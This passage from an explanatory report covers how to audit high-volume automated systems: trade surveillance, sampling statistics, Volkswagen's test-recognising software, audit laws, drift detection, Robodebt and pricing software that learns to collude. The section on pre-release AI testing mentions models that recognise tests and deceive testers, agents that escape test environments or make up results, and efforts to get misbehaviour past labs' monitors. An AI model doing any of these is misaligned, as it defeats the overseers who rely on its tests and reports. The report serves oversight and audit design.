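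Some of the opposition would remain even if the database cost nothing. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce on people's right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Removing names does not fully answer this objection, since the database still follows every customer's trades and regulators can ask a broker for the name. Yet a record that began only when suspicion arose would miss the events that caused the suspicion. When the harm is over in milliseconds, those events are most of what investigators need, so any compromise has to limit who may search the data and for what reason. In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on such limits, including how to stop officials from targeting someone out of political or personal hostility.

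On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the database itself. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that a new Rule 17a-26 would make exchanges and brokers send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or its designee. Congress would fund the system, and the SEC aims to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1.

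The proposal addresses the court's main concern by making the body that runs the database answer to Congress for its budget. It has wide support in the industry, including from Citadel and several exchanges, which would no longer have to pay. The American Securities Association also welcomed it, even though the association had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and a tool of government surveillance, and the plan would put the data more directly in the government's hands. The new risk is that Congress might provide too little money. The SEC might then have to collect fewer events or delete them sooner, and investigators might not discover what was missing until after the next crash.

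## Auditing a system that produces more records than anyone can read

The Consolidated Audit Trail took in about 611 billion events per trading day in 2024. A person who read one event a second without stopping would need more than 19,000 years to read a single day's events. Most systems produce far fewer records, but a busy AI agent can log more actions in a week than an auditor could read in a year.

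The auditor therefore has to choose which records to read, either at random or by focusing on those most likely to contain a problem. An audit can examine past records, run the system on test cases or inspect the firm's procedures. Someone also has to decide how often to repeat it, how much access the auditor gets and who pays. Good sampling cannot make up for bad decisions on these matters, because a firm that picks which records the auditor may see can keep problems out of any sample.

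### How many records to read

Suppose a violation occurs in a proportion *p* of a system's actions, and an auditor draws *n* records at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident of seeing at least one violation, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

| How often the violation occurs | Random records needed | Reading time at one minute each |
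|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 50,000 hours |

The number of records an auditor needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the log, unless the sample is a large part of it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that occurs in 1 in 10,000 records, an auditor needs a random sample of about 30,000, whether the system took ten million actions or ten billion. With a sample of 500, the chance is under 5 per cent.

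If the auditor reads 30,000 records and finds no violations, the violation rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A system that takes 100 million actions a year could still commit nearly 10,000 violations in that time. If the auditor finds exactly one violation, the rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

### Clusters, and sampling by risk

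This arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws each record separately from the whole period. Auditors often prefer to take complete days so that they can follow an order from start to finish, but this can miss violations that come in clusters. Knight Capital's faulty trades all fell within 45 minutes on one of about 250 trading days that year. An auditor who read 3,000 records from each of ten randomly chosen days would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including that day. If the faulty trades made up 1 in 250 of the year's total, the same 30,000 records drawn from across the year would have contained about 120 of them.

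Violations can also cluster among certain people. Suppose claimants with two jobs receive 0.5 per cent of an agency's payments, and its software gets 2 per cent of those payments wrong but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of all payments would need 29,956 records to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. An auditor who suspected a problem with second jobs could sample only that group and would need 149 records for the same chance.

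Targeting a group saves work only if the auditor suspects the right one. If the auditor looks at claimants with children instead, the sample will contain no errors however large it is. A firm that knows which records auditors usually pick can also take special care with them. It is safer to divide the effort between the riskiest records and a random sample of all records, and to report the two results separately, since the error rate in a high-risk group does not apply to the whole system.

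### Screening every record

Software can check every stored record for compliance instead of a sample. This is better than sampling when violations are rare and the records contain the facts needed to recognise them. In securities trading, Article 13 of the European Commission's RTS 6 already requires firms to monitor all trading through their systems, including their clients', for signs of market manipulation. According to a recital, alerts should come by the following day, and firms should set the software to keep both false alarms and missed cases low.

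Suppose a log has ten million records, of which 1,000 are violations. Software that catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other records would produce about 10,900 alerts. Only about one alert in twelve would be correct, but reviewers who checked them all would find 900 violations. If they read 10,900 random records instead, they would expect to find about one.

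A program can check every record and still miss the errors if it applies the wrong test. One that compared each Robodebt demand with the scheme's averaging formula would have approved every correctly averaged debt. To find the fault, an auditor had to use some claimants' fortnightly payslips to work out what they really owed, then compare that with the demands. A small sample was enough, because averaging goes wrong whenever someone's income is uneven.

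### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. The engine software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full when these matched the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the official test, because the cars would have passed every time.

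The discovery came partly by accident, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show that diesel cars sold in the United States were cleaner than European ones. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Emissions from a Volkswagen Jetta were 15 to 35 times the limit and those from a Passat were 5 to 20 times the limit, though both cars met it in the laboratory. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

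The engineers published their findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then tested updated cars on the road and on a new laboratory routine that repeated one part of the standard test. Emissions climbed as the routine went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

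Since September 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test. The first version of the rule let a diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. The test drives also have to stay within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer still knows roughly what the test will be like.

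Auditors of other software can apply the same remedy more easily, because the system's log already records its real use. If a pricing tool recommends moderate prices in the auditor's test and much higher ones to real shops with similar costs and demand in the same week, the auditor should ask why. The comparison needs a log that the tool cannot alter and test cases that look like ordinary work.

### Three audit duties in force

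Laws differ widely on who should audit and what the audit should cover. Audit duties now apply to trading firms, large online platforms and New York City employers.

| | RTS 6, Article 9 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have the audit | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion |
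| Who does it | The firm's risk management staff, checked by its internal auditors if it has any | An outside auditor | An outside auditor |
| Who pays | The firm | The platform | The employer or the tool's seller |
| How often | Every year | At least every year | Within the year before the tool is used |
| What it covers | Trading systems, governance, continuity plans and legal compliance | The platform's duties under the Act, such as those on illegal content and systemic risks | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity |
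| Who sees the result | Senior management | Regulators, then the public | The public, in summary |

RTS 6 has the widest technical scope but requires the least independence. The risk staff who write the report must involve people with the necessary technical knowledge, tell the compliance staff about any deficiencies, and see that the firm fixes them. These people know the software better than any outsider could, but they work for the firm. A small firm without internal auditors can complete the process without anyone independent reading the report.

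The Digital Services Act has rules meant to keep auditors independent of the platforms that pay them. An auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audit in the year before or the year after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then issues an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not positive, the platform has a month to explain in a report how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. The platform still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

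All three duties recur every year. If faults begin at random times, a yearly audit finds them after six months on average, assuming it finds them. For a trading program, the damage is long over by then, and the audit can only prevent a repeat. A slow fault may go unnoticed through several audits unless someone compares their results over time, using methods that detect gradual harm.

### What happened in New York

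Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires an auditor to calculate the share of candidates in each group whom the tool selects and divide it by the share in the most successful group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not prohibit a tool with a poor result, although the published figure may help someone sue under discrimination law.

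In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether employers were complying. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit that an applicant could find.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their hiring tools meet this definition, and they do not have to publish the decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or thinks its tool falls outside the definition. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

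In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants seldom know that software has ranked them, so complaints were a poor source of information. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, which misdirected three-quarters of them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

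The city had no list of employers who used the tools, so it had no population to sample from, and better statistics would not have helped. A duty to register each tool, or to file a short statement explaining why the law does not apply, would have given the department filings to check.

### Auditing AI models before their release

A company may use an AI model internally for months before selling it, and outsiders have few records of what the model does in that time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished version shortly before release is too late. By then, a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could already have done damage inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A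 model may also recognise that it is being tested and deceive the testers, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, even if nobody programmed it to.

Outsiders can also learn from misbehaviour that has already happened. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations and would need broad access to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

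The Decoder reports that METR has catalogued 44 cases in which agents escaped from test environments, made up results or did things their users had not wanted. We cannot calculate a rate from this number, because nobody has counted the tasks on which the agents behaved, and it includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. A short list of incidents from a single company would be just as hard to interpret, because the model may behave well, the company's monitoring may miss things, or the model may not yet have had an opportunity to do anything serious. An auditor who starts from recorded incidents therefore also has to test whether the record understates the risk.

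Even METR's access has varied greatly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to go on, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

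Even an unused veto weakens the evidence a little, because readers see only the reviews that a company allowed. A reviewer who has only a document can still find faults in its reasoning, but cannot find incidents that it leaves out. For example, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

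Anthropic has since gone further. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* in October that METR's researchers would be able to use the company's internal systems much as its staff do. Apollo Research recommends this arrangement for all meaningful outside testing, though it is preparing to offer the service itself. Evaluators who work inside a company learn where its records are and which of them are unreliable. They may also come to depend on the company's goodwill, and the company can withdraw voluntary access at any time. The Digital Services Act gives auditors a better guarantee, a legal right to see the data.

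METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This is a weaker tie than a fee, but an evaluator cannot do its work without that access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit this kind of risk in the usual sense, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An emissions auditor compares a measurement with a legal limit. Companies make no comparably standard claims about whether humans might lose control of their AI systems, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A good score on a safety benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. The objection applies less to the incident investigations that METR wants than to a pass-or-fail certificate,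 because researchers can find out what an agent did before anyone has agreed on an acceptable level of risk.

### Using AI to audit AI

Like a fixed check, an AI model can read every record, but it can also apply tests that are hard to write as code, such as whether an agent misled a customer. If examining a conversation costs a tenth of a cent, a firm can screen a million for $1,000. People spending five minutes on each would need more than 83,000 hours.

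An auditing model may miss the same violations as the model it audits. Suppose an agent carries out 10 per cent of unlawful requests because it does not recognise that they are unlawful, and the auditing model overlooks 10 per cent of unlawful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of the unlawful requests get past both. If the auditing model is a copy of the agent, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. Kahani and colleagues' cross-check of C-Trace had this weakness, since the same model was both agent and judge.

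In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models were. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models that shared a developer or a basic design made more similar mistakes. Buying the auditing model from another company therefore helps, but less than one would hope, because the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

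An auditing model can also miss errors because of the evidence it reads. If it reads the agent's summary of its own work, it will repeat whatever the summary gets wrong. It should instead read the original log, including the replies from outside systems such as a payment service.

A firm can estimate how much the auditing model misses by having people check a random sample of its decisions. The sample must include records that the model passed as well as those it flagged. Let *N* be the number of records and *F* the number flagged. If people find that a share *a* of the flagged sample and a share *b* of the passed sample are real violations, the estimated total is

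*aF* + *b*(*N* − *F*).

Suppose the model flags 10,000 of a million conversations. People check 500 of those and confirm 400 as violations, so about 8,000 of the flags are right. They also check 2,000 of the 990,000 conversations that the model passed and find four violations. At that rate of 0.2 per cent, the model missed about 1,980 violations, or roughly a fifth of all violations.

Four is a small number to rely on, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the missed violations is wide, from about 540 to 5,070. The model may therefore have missed anywhere from 6 to 39 per cent of all violations. Checking more of the passed conversations would narrow the range. Reviewers readily defer to software, so they should not see the model's verdict before reaching their own. A second person should repeat some of the checks, because reviewers miss violations too.

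This method requires a lot of reading when violations are very rare. If only 1 in 100,000 of the records the model passed contains a violation, people would have to read about 300,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. In that case, the firm can plant artificial violations in the log and count how many the model finds. If it finds all of 300, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. METR has done something similar with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, deliberately looking for ways to get misbehaviour past them. Planted violations only test whether the model catches tricks that somebody has thought of, so the firm still needs people to read some ordinary records.

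## Detecting harm that builds up over months or years

Each record can look ordinary even as harm slowly builds up, so an overseer has to compare many records over a long time. This requires a repeated measurement, a reference figure to compare it with, and someone who must act when the two differ too much.

### Why slow harm stays unseen

Harm can build up through changes that are each too small to notice. Suppose a benefits tool approves 60 per cent of claims, and its approval rate then falls by half a percentage point every month. After two years it will approve only 48 per cent. An alarm that sounds when the rate drops by more than two points from one month to the next will never go off, but one that compares each month with the original 60 per cent will sound in the fifth month. Gradual change in a system's behaviour or results after someone has approved it is called drift.

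Some harm is visible only across many decisions. A rejected job applicant knows about one rejection, which may well have been fair. Only someone who can see thousands of decisions can tell that the software selects women less often than men with similar qualifications.

The result may also arrive long after the decision. A lender finds out whether a loan was sound only when the borrower repays it or stops paying. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this "label delay" and points out that the right answer sometimes never becomes known. An employer, for example, never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. In the meantime, Solozobov suggests watching for changes in the system's input data, in how long decisions take and in how often staff override them.

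These substitutes give an early warning, but they can mislead. A recession changes the mix of people applying for loans without making the lender's software wrong. A system that has been wrong since its first day may show no change, so a monitor that detects only drift will miss the error.

### Baseline, indicator, threshold and the person who must act

To catch slow harm, an overseer has to settle four things before the system starts: a baseline for comparison, a numerical indicator that someone can calculate regularly, a threshold value that requires a response, and the name of the person who must respond. The figures in this table are illustrations, and a real overseer would have to justify them.

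| System | Baseline | Indicator | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit debts | The debt worked out from payslips | Share of 200 sampled demands that are wrong | 5% | An official who can suspend all demands |
| Hiring tool | The selection rate for the most successful group | Difference between the groups' rates | A gap too large to put down to chance | The head of recruitment |
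| Fuel pricing software | Margins at similar stations without the software | Difference in margins | 10% for three months | The competition authority |
| Software that reads medical scans | Accuracy when the regulator authorised it | Share of confirmed cancers that it missed | Two percentage points above the original rate | The hospital's head of radiology |

A system's own past behaviour is a convenient baseline, but it is valid only if that behaviour was lawful, so the baseline for the benefit debts comes from payslips. The indicator also has to measure the harm itself. An agency that counts only the demands it sends and the money it recovers will report steady success even if most of the demands are wrong.

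### How long a test needs

A small gap between two groups may be due to chance, and it takes a lot of data to rule that out. Suppose a hiring system selects 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. New York's auditors would report this as an impact ratio of 0.80.

The overseer chooses a significance level of 5 per cent, which means accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the system really treats both groups alike. The overseer also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

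*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, *n* is about 3,200. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month, that takes 32 months.

| Selection rates | Applicants needed in each group | Time at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | About 430 | Just over 4 months |
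| 10% and 8% | About 3,200 | 32 months |
| 10% and 9% | About 13,500 | More than 11 years |

The harm continues while the overseer waits. If the system should have selected women at the same rate as men, it will have wrongly passed over about 64 women after 32 months, and there is still a one in five chance that the test will not detect the disparity.

Accepting more false alarms by testing at a significance level of 10 per cent would shorten the wait only slightly, to about 25 months. Combining data from several employers helps far more. If ten employers of this size use the same tool, the seller could gather 3,200 applicants from each group in little more than three months. The seller would have to compare men with women within each company before combining the results. Otherwise, a company that rejects nearly everyone and attracts mostly women could create a gap in the combined data that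 no employer's own figures show.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Overseers should not wait 32 months before looking at the data, and few would. But the more often they look, the more likely they are to find an apparent gap that is due to chance. If the system treats everyone alike and the overseer tests each month's new applicants separately at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 months is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent.

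Testing the running total instead carries a lower risk of a false alarm, because each test reuses most of the earlier data. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) shows that the risk still grows well beyond 5 per cent as tests are repeated.

| Looks at the running total, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
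| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the risks add up to 5 per cent over the whole series. With five planned looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses a significance level of about 1.6 per cent each time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method starts with an extremely strict level and relaxes it to about 4.1 per cent by the last look.

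In the hiring example, the O'Brien–Fleming method would need at most 33 months, one more than a single test. Pocock's method could take nearly 40 months, but it detects large gaps sooner. If the system selected 10 per cent of men and only 4 per cent of women, Pocock's method would probably raise the alarm at the first look, after seven months, while O'Brien–Fleming might well not do so until the second. Drug trials often use O'Brien–Fleming because stopping early on weak evidence is a serious mistake. An overseer who only has to open an investigation can usually use Pocock's.

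Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an overseer check the evidence after every decision. Suppose an acceptable system makes 1 per cent of its decisions wrongly and a faulty one 2 per cent. The overseer keeps a running score that starts at 1, doubling it for each wrong decision and multiplying it by 0.98/0.99 for each correct one. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a faulty system, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 16, which can happen after just four wrong decisions in a row at the start. If the score falls to about 0.2, the test ends in the system's favour. When the system is faulty, the test takes about 490 decisions on average to reach a conclusion, compared with roughly 790 for a test that uses a fixed number of decisions.

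Wald's test checks whether a system is faulty now, but drift may begin years after approval. A long run of good results would push the score so low that a new fault would take a long time to raise it again. The usual remedy, proposed by E. S. Page in 1954, is to keep the score from falling below 1. The test then has no natural end, so it will eventually give a false alarm. Designers therefore choose the threshold by deciding how long the system should run, on average, between false alarms.

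### Robodebt

The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme was large and present from the start, and people inside the government knew about it before the scheme began. Detecting it therefore did not require careful statistical analysis.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Under Australian law, these benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department then invited the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

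Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in thirteen fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other thirteen and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to have hidden it. As Austaxpolicy explains, students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

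Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually with the person's agreement that it reflected their real earnings. Robodebt made it automatic. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, the earliest beginning in 2010. People had to find payslips up to five years old to defend themselves, and some received a 10 per cent penalty.

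A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The government's summary of the commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a series of warnings.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law | The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging |
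| 2014 | Human Services found that over 95% of averaged debts differed from those its staff worked out by hand | Officials continued to develop the scheme |
| May–June 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond, so the department would have to average far more often than planned | The scheme began on 1 July, and a written briefing on the results never went to the department's head |
| 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers that staff could not investigate cases properly | The online version went live in July |
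| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor stopped |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Nobody had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers thought that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects | It took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
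| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging was unlawful | The minister learned of it on 29 October and announced the end of debts based on averaging alone on 19 November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have stopped the scheme in early 2017. The Social Services department first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over and falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. In an April report, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers and officials cited the report for years. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The commission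 called both officials' conduct serious corruption, but did not have enough admissible evidence to refer them for prosecution. It cleared the four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

The tribunal's decisions were the closest thing to an ongoing measure of the scheme's errors. The Canberra Times reports that the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate in 431 cases, and accepted averaging in 114. This 79 per cent failure rate cannot be applied to all the debts, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But unlike Carney's decisions, the 114 that accepted averaging did not address whether it was lawful.

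Nobody was required to count these rulings. First-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, so each person who appealed had to start from scratch. If the department had appealed, the second tier would have made the issue public. The official in charge of appeals told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily (2023) reported her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Without reading them all, a clerk could have recorded in a spreadsheet whether each ruling on an averaged debt upheld it. An alert set to go off when, say, 20 per cent of those rulings went against the department would have drawn attention to the problem long before the 431st loss.

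The department's indicators of success were the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved. Critics also used a poor measure. They spoke of a "20 per cent error rate" because about 80 per cent of the first letters sent in late 2016 led to a debt. This rate counted people who had managed to show that they owed nothing, but missed everyone whose debt was wrong. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. Their deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but not the scheme.

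The scheme closed on 30 June 2020. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, it settled a class action for A$112 million, before the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known. A Federal Court judge approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that this settlement is worth A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

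Some of the money is still in dispute. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the company that financed the case had appealed over its share. In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the claimants' payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) had reported that the government planned to do this.

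The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. These measures would have made the warnings harder to miss, but would have done less about officials who saw a warning and chose to carry on.

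### Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

People ignored the evidence about Robodebt even though the law was clear. Researchers have found evidence of harm from pricing software, but the law may not prohibit what causes that harm.

Competition law in the United States and the EU generally forbids sellers to agree on prices, whether openly or through looser coordination. Chesterman pointed out that pricing software may keep prices high without any such agreement.

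In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude. They simulated a market in which two sellers repeatedly chose prices from a list of fifteen. Each used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. Neither program could send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

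In most settings, the sellers' profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices high. With four sellers, profits were still 56 per cent of the way to the monopoly level.

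The study shows that simple software can learn to collude unaided in a stable market where both sellers use the same method. Learning took about 850,000 rounds in a typical experiment, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour, or 19 months for one that changed it every minute. Companies could shorten this by training their programs in simulations beforehand. The study cannot show how often such collusion happens in real markets, which have changing costs, new competitors and different programs.

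In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for gradual harm among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany requires stations to report every price change to a public database, so the economists had years of detailed prices. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices more often.

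Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both did, average margins rose by 28 per cent, and the increase began only about a year later. If the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay, the isolated stations should have gained too.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. The delay is consistent with the programs learning, and it means that an overseer who compared margins after three months would have found no effect. But the economists could not see the code or the companies' communications. The stations might have bought from the same supplier, or managers might have changed the settings as they came to trust the product. The study measures harm to customers but does not establish whether anyone broke the law.

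A competition authority could go further by obtaining copies of two sellers' programs and repeating the forced price cut in a simulation. A punishing price cut by the other program, followed by a return to the high price, would suggest collusion rather than, say, a general rise in costs, but it would not prove an agreement between the owners.

In 2025, US courts and legislatures mostly dealt with an easier case, in which competitors use the same software. In August, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by separately licensing the same pricing tool. The customers who sued had not claimed on appeal that the tool pooled the hotels' confidential data. In November, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under its terms, the software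 could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least twelve months old.

New York's ban on software that coordinates rents between landlords took effect in December 2025. A broader California law took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a pricing tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, if two or more businesses use the tool and it draws on competitors' data. It also forbids pressuring a business into adopting the tool's prices. Cases under the state's competition law are now easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

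None of these measures clearly covers the sellers in the simulation, who used separate programs and had no agreement. Banning high prices reached independently would be difficult, because a court would have to decide what the competitive price should have been. A legislature could instead require sellers to test their programs for punishment strategies before using them, but that test would not detect a strategy the program learned a year later.

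### Monitoring duties after approval

Approval shows how a system performed when it was tested. Lawmakers have started to require evidence from later periods too, including the time between periodic audits.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must have a written monitoring plan and use the data to evaluate the systems' "continuous compliance" with the Act. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and, where relevant, inform the provider. Their monitoring matters because the provider often cannot see the outcomes. For example, a company that sells hiring software may never learn whom its customers hired.

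Article 72 lets the provider choose the indicators and thresholds. A provider could check average accuracy every month, find it stable and miss a widening gap between two groups. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but slow harm may never produce anything that looks like an incident. The Digital Omnibus defers the logging duties and the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with.

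The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with changes that the manufacturer makes deliberately. Normally, a significant change to a medical device needs a new authorisation, which discourages companies from improving software that learns from data. Since a 2022 amendment to the law, a manufacturer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out the methods for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

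For example, a plan might let a company retrain its scan-reading software for a new type of scanner, as long as the software still detects at least 90 per cent of cancers in a specified test. This sets the threshold before anyone has a commercial reason to lower it. If a plan instead let the detection rate fall by one percentage point with each update, ten updates could lower it from 95 to 85 per cent without breaching the plan. Plans should therefore also require comparison with the version that the FDA first authorised.

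A change plan does not by itself catch problems in unchanged software, which may become less accurate if a hospital starts treating older patients or buys a different scanner.

### A time limit for the response

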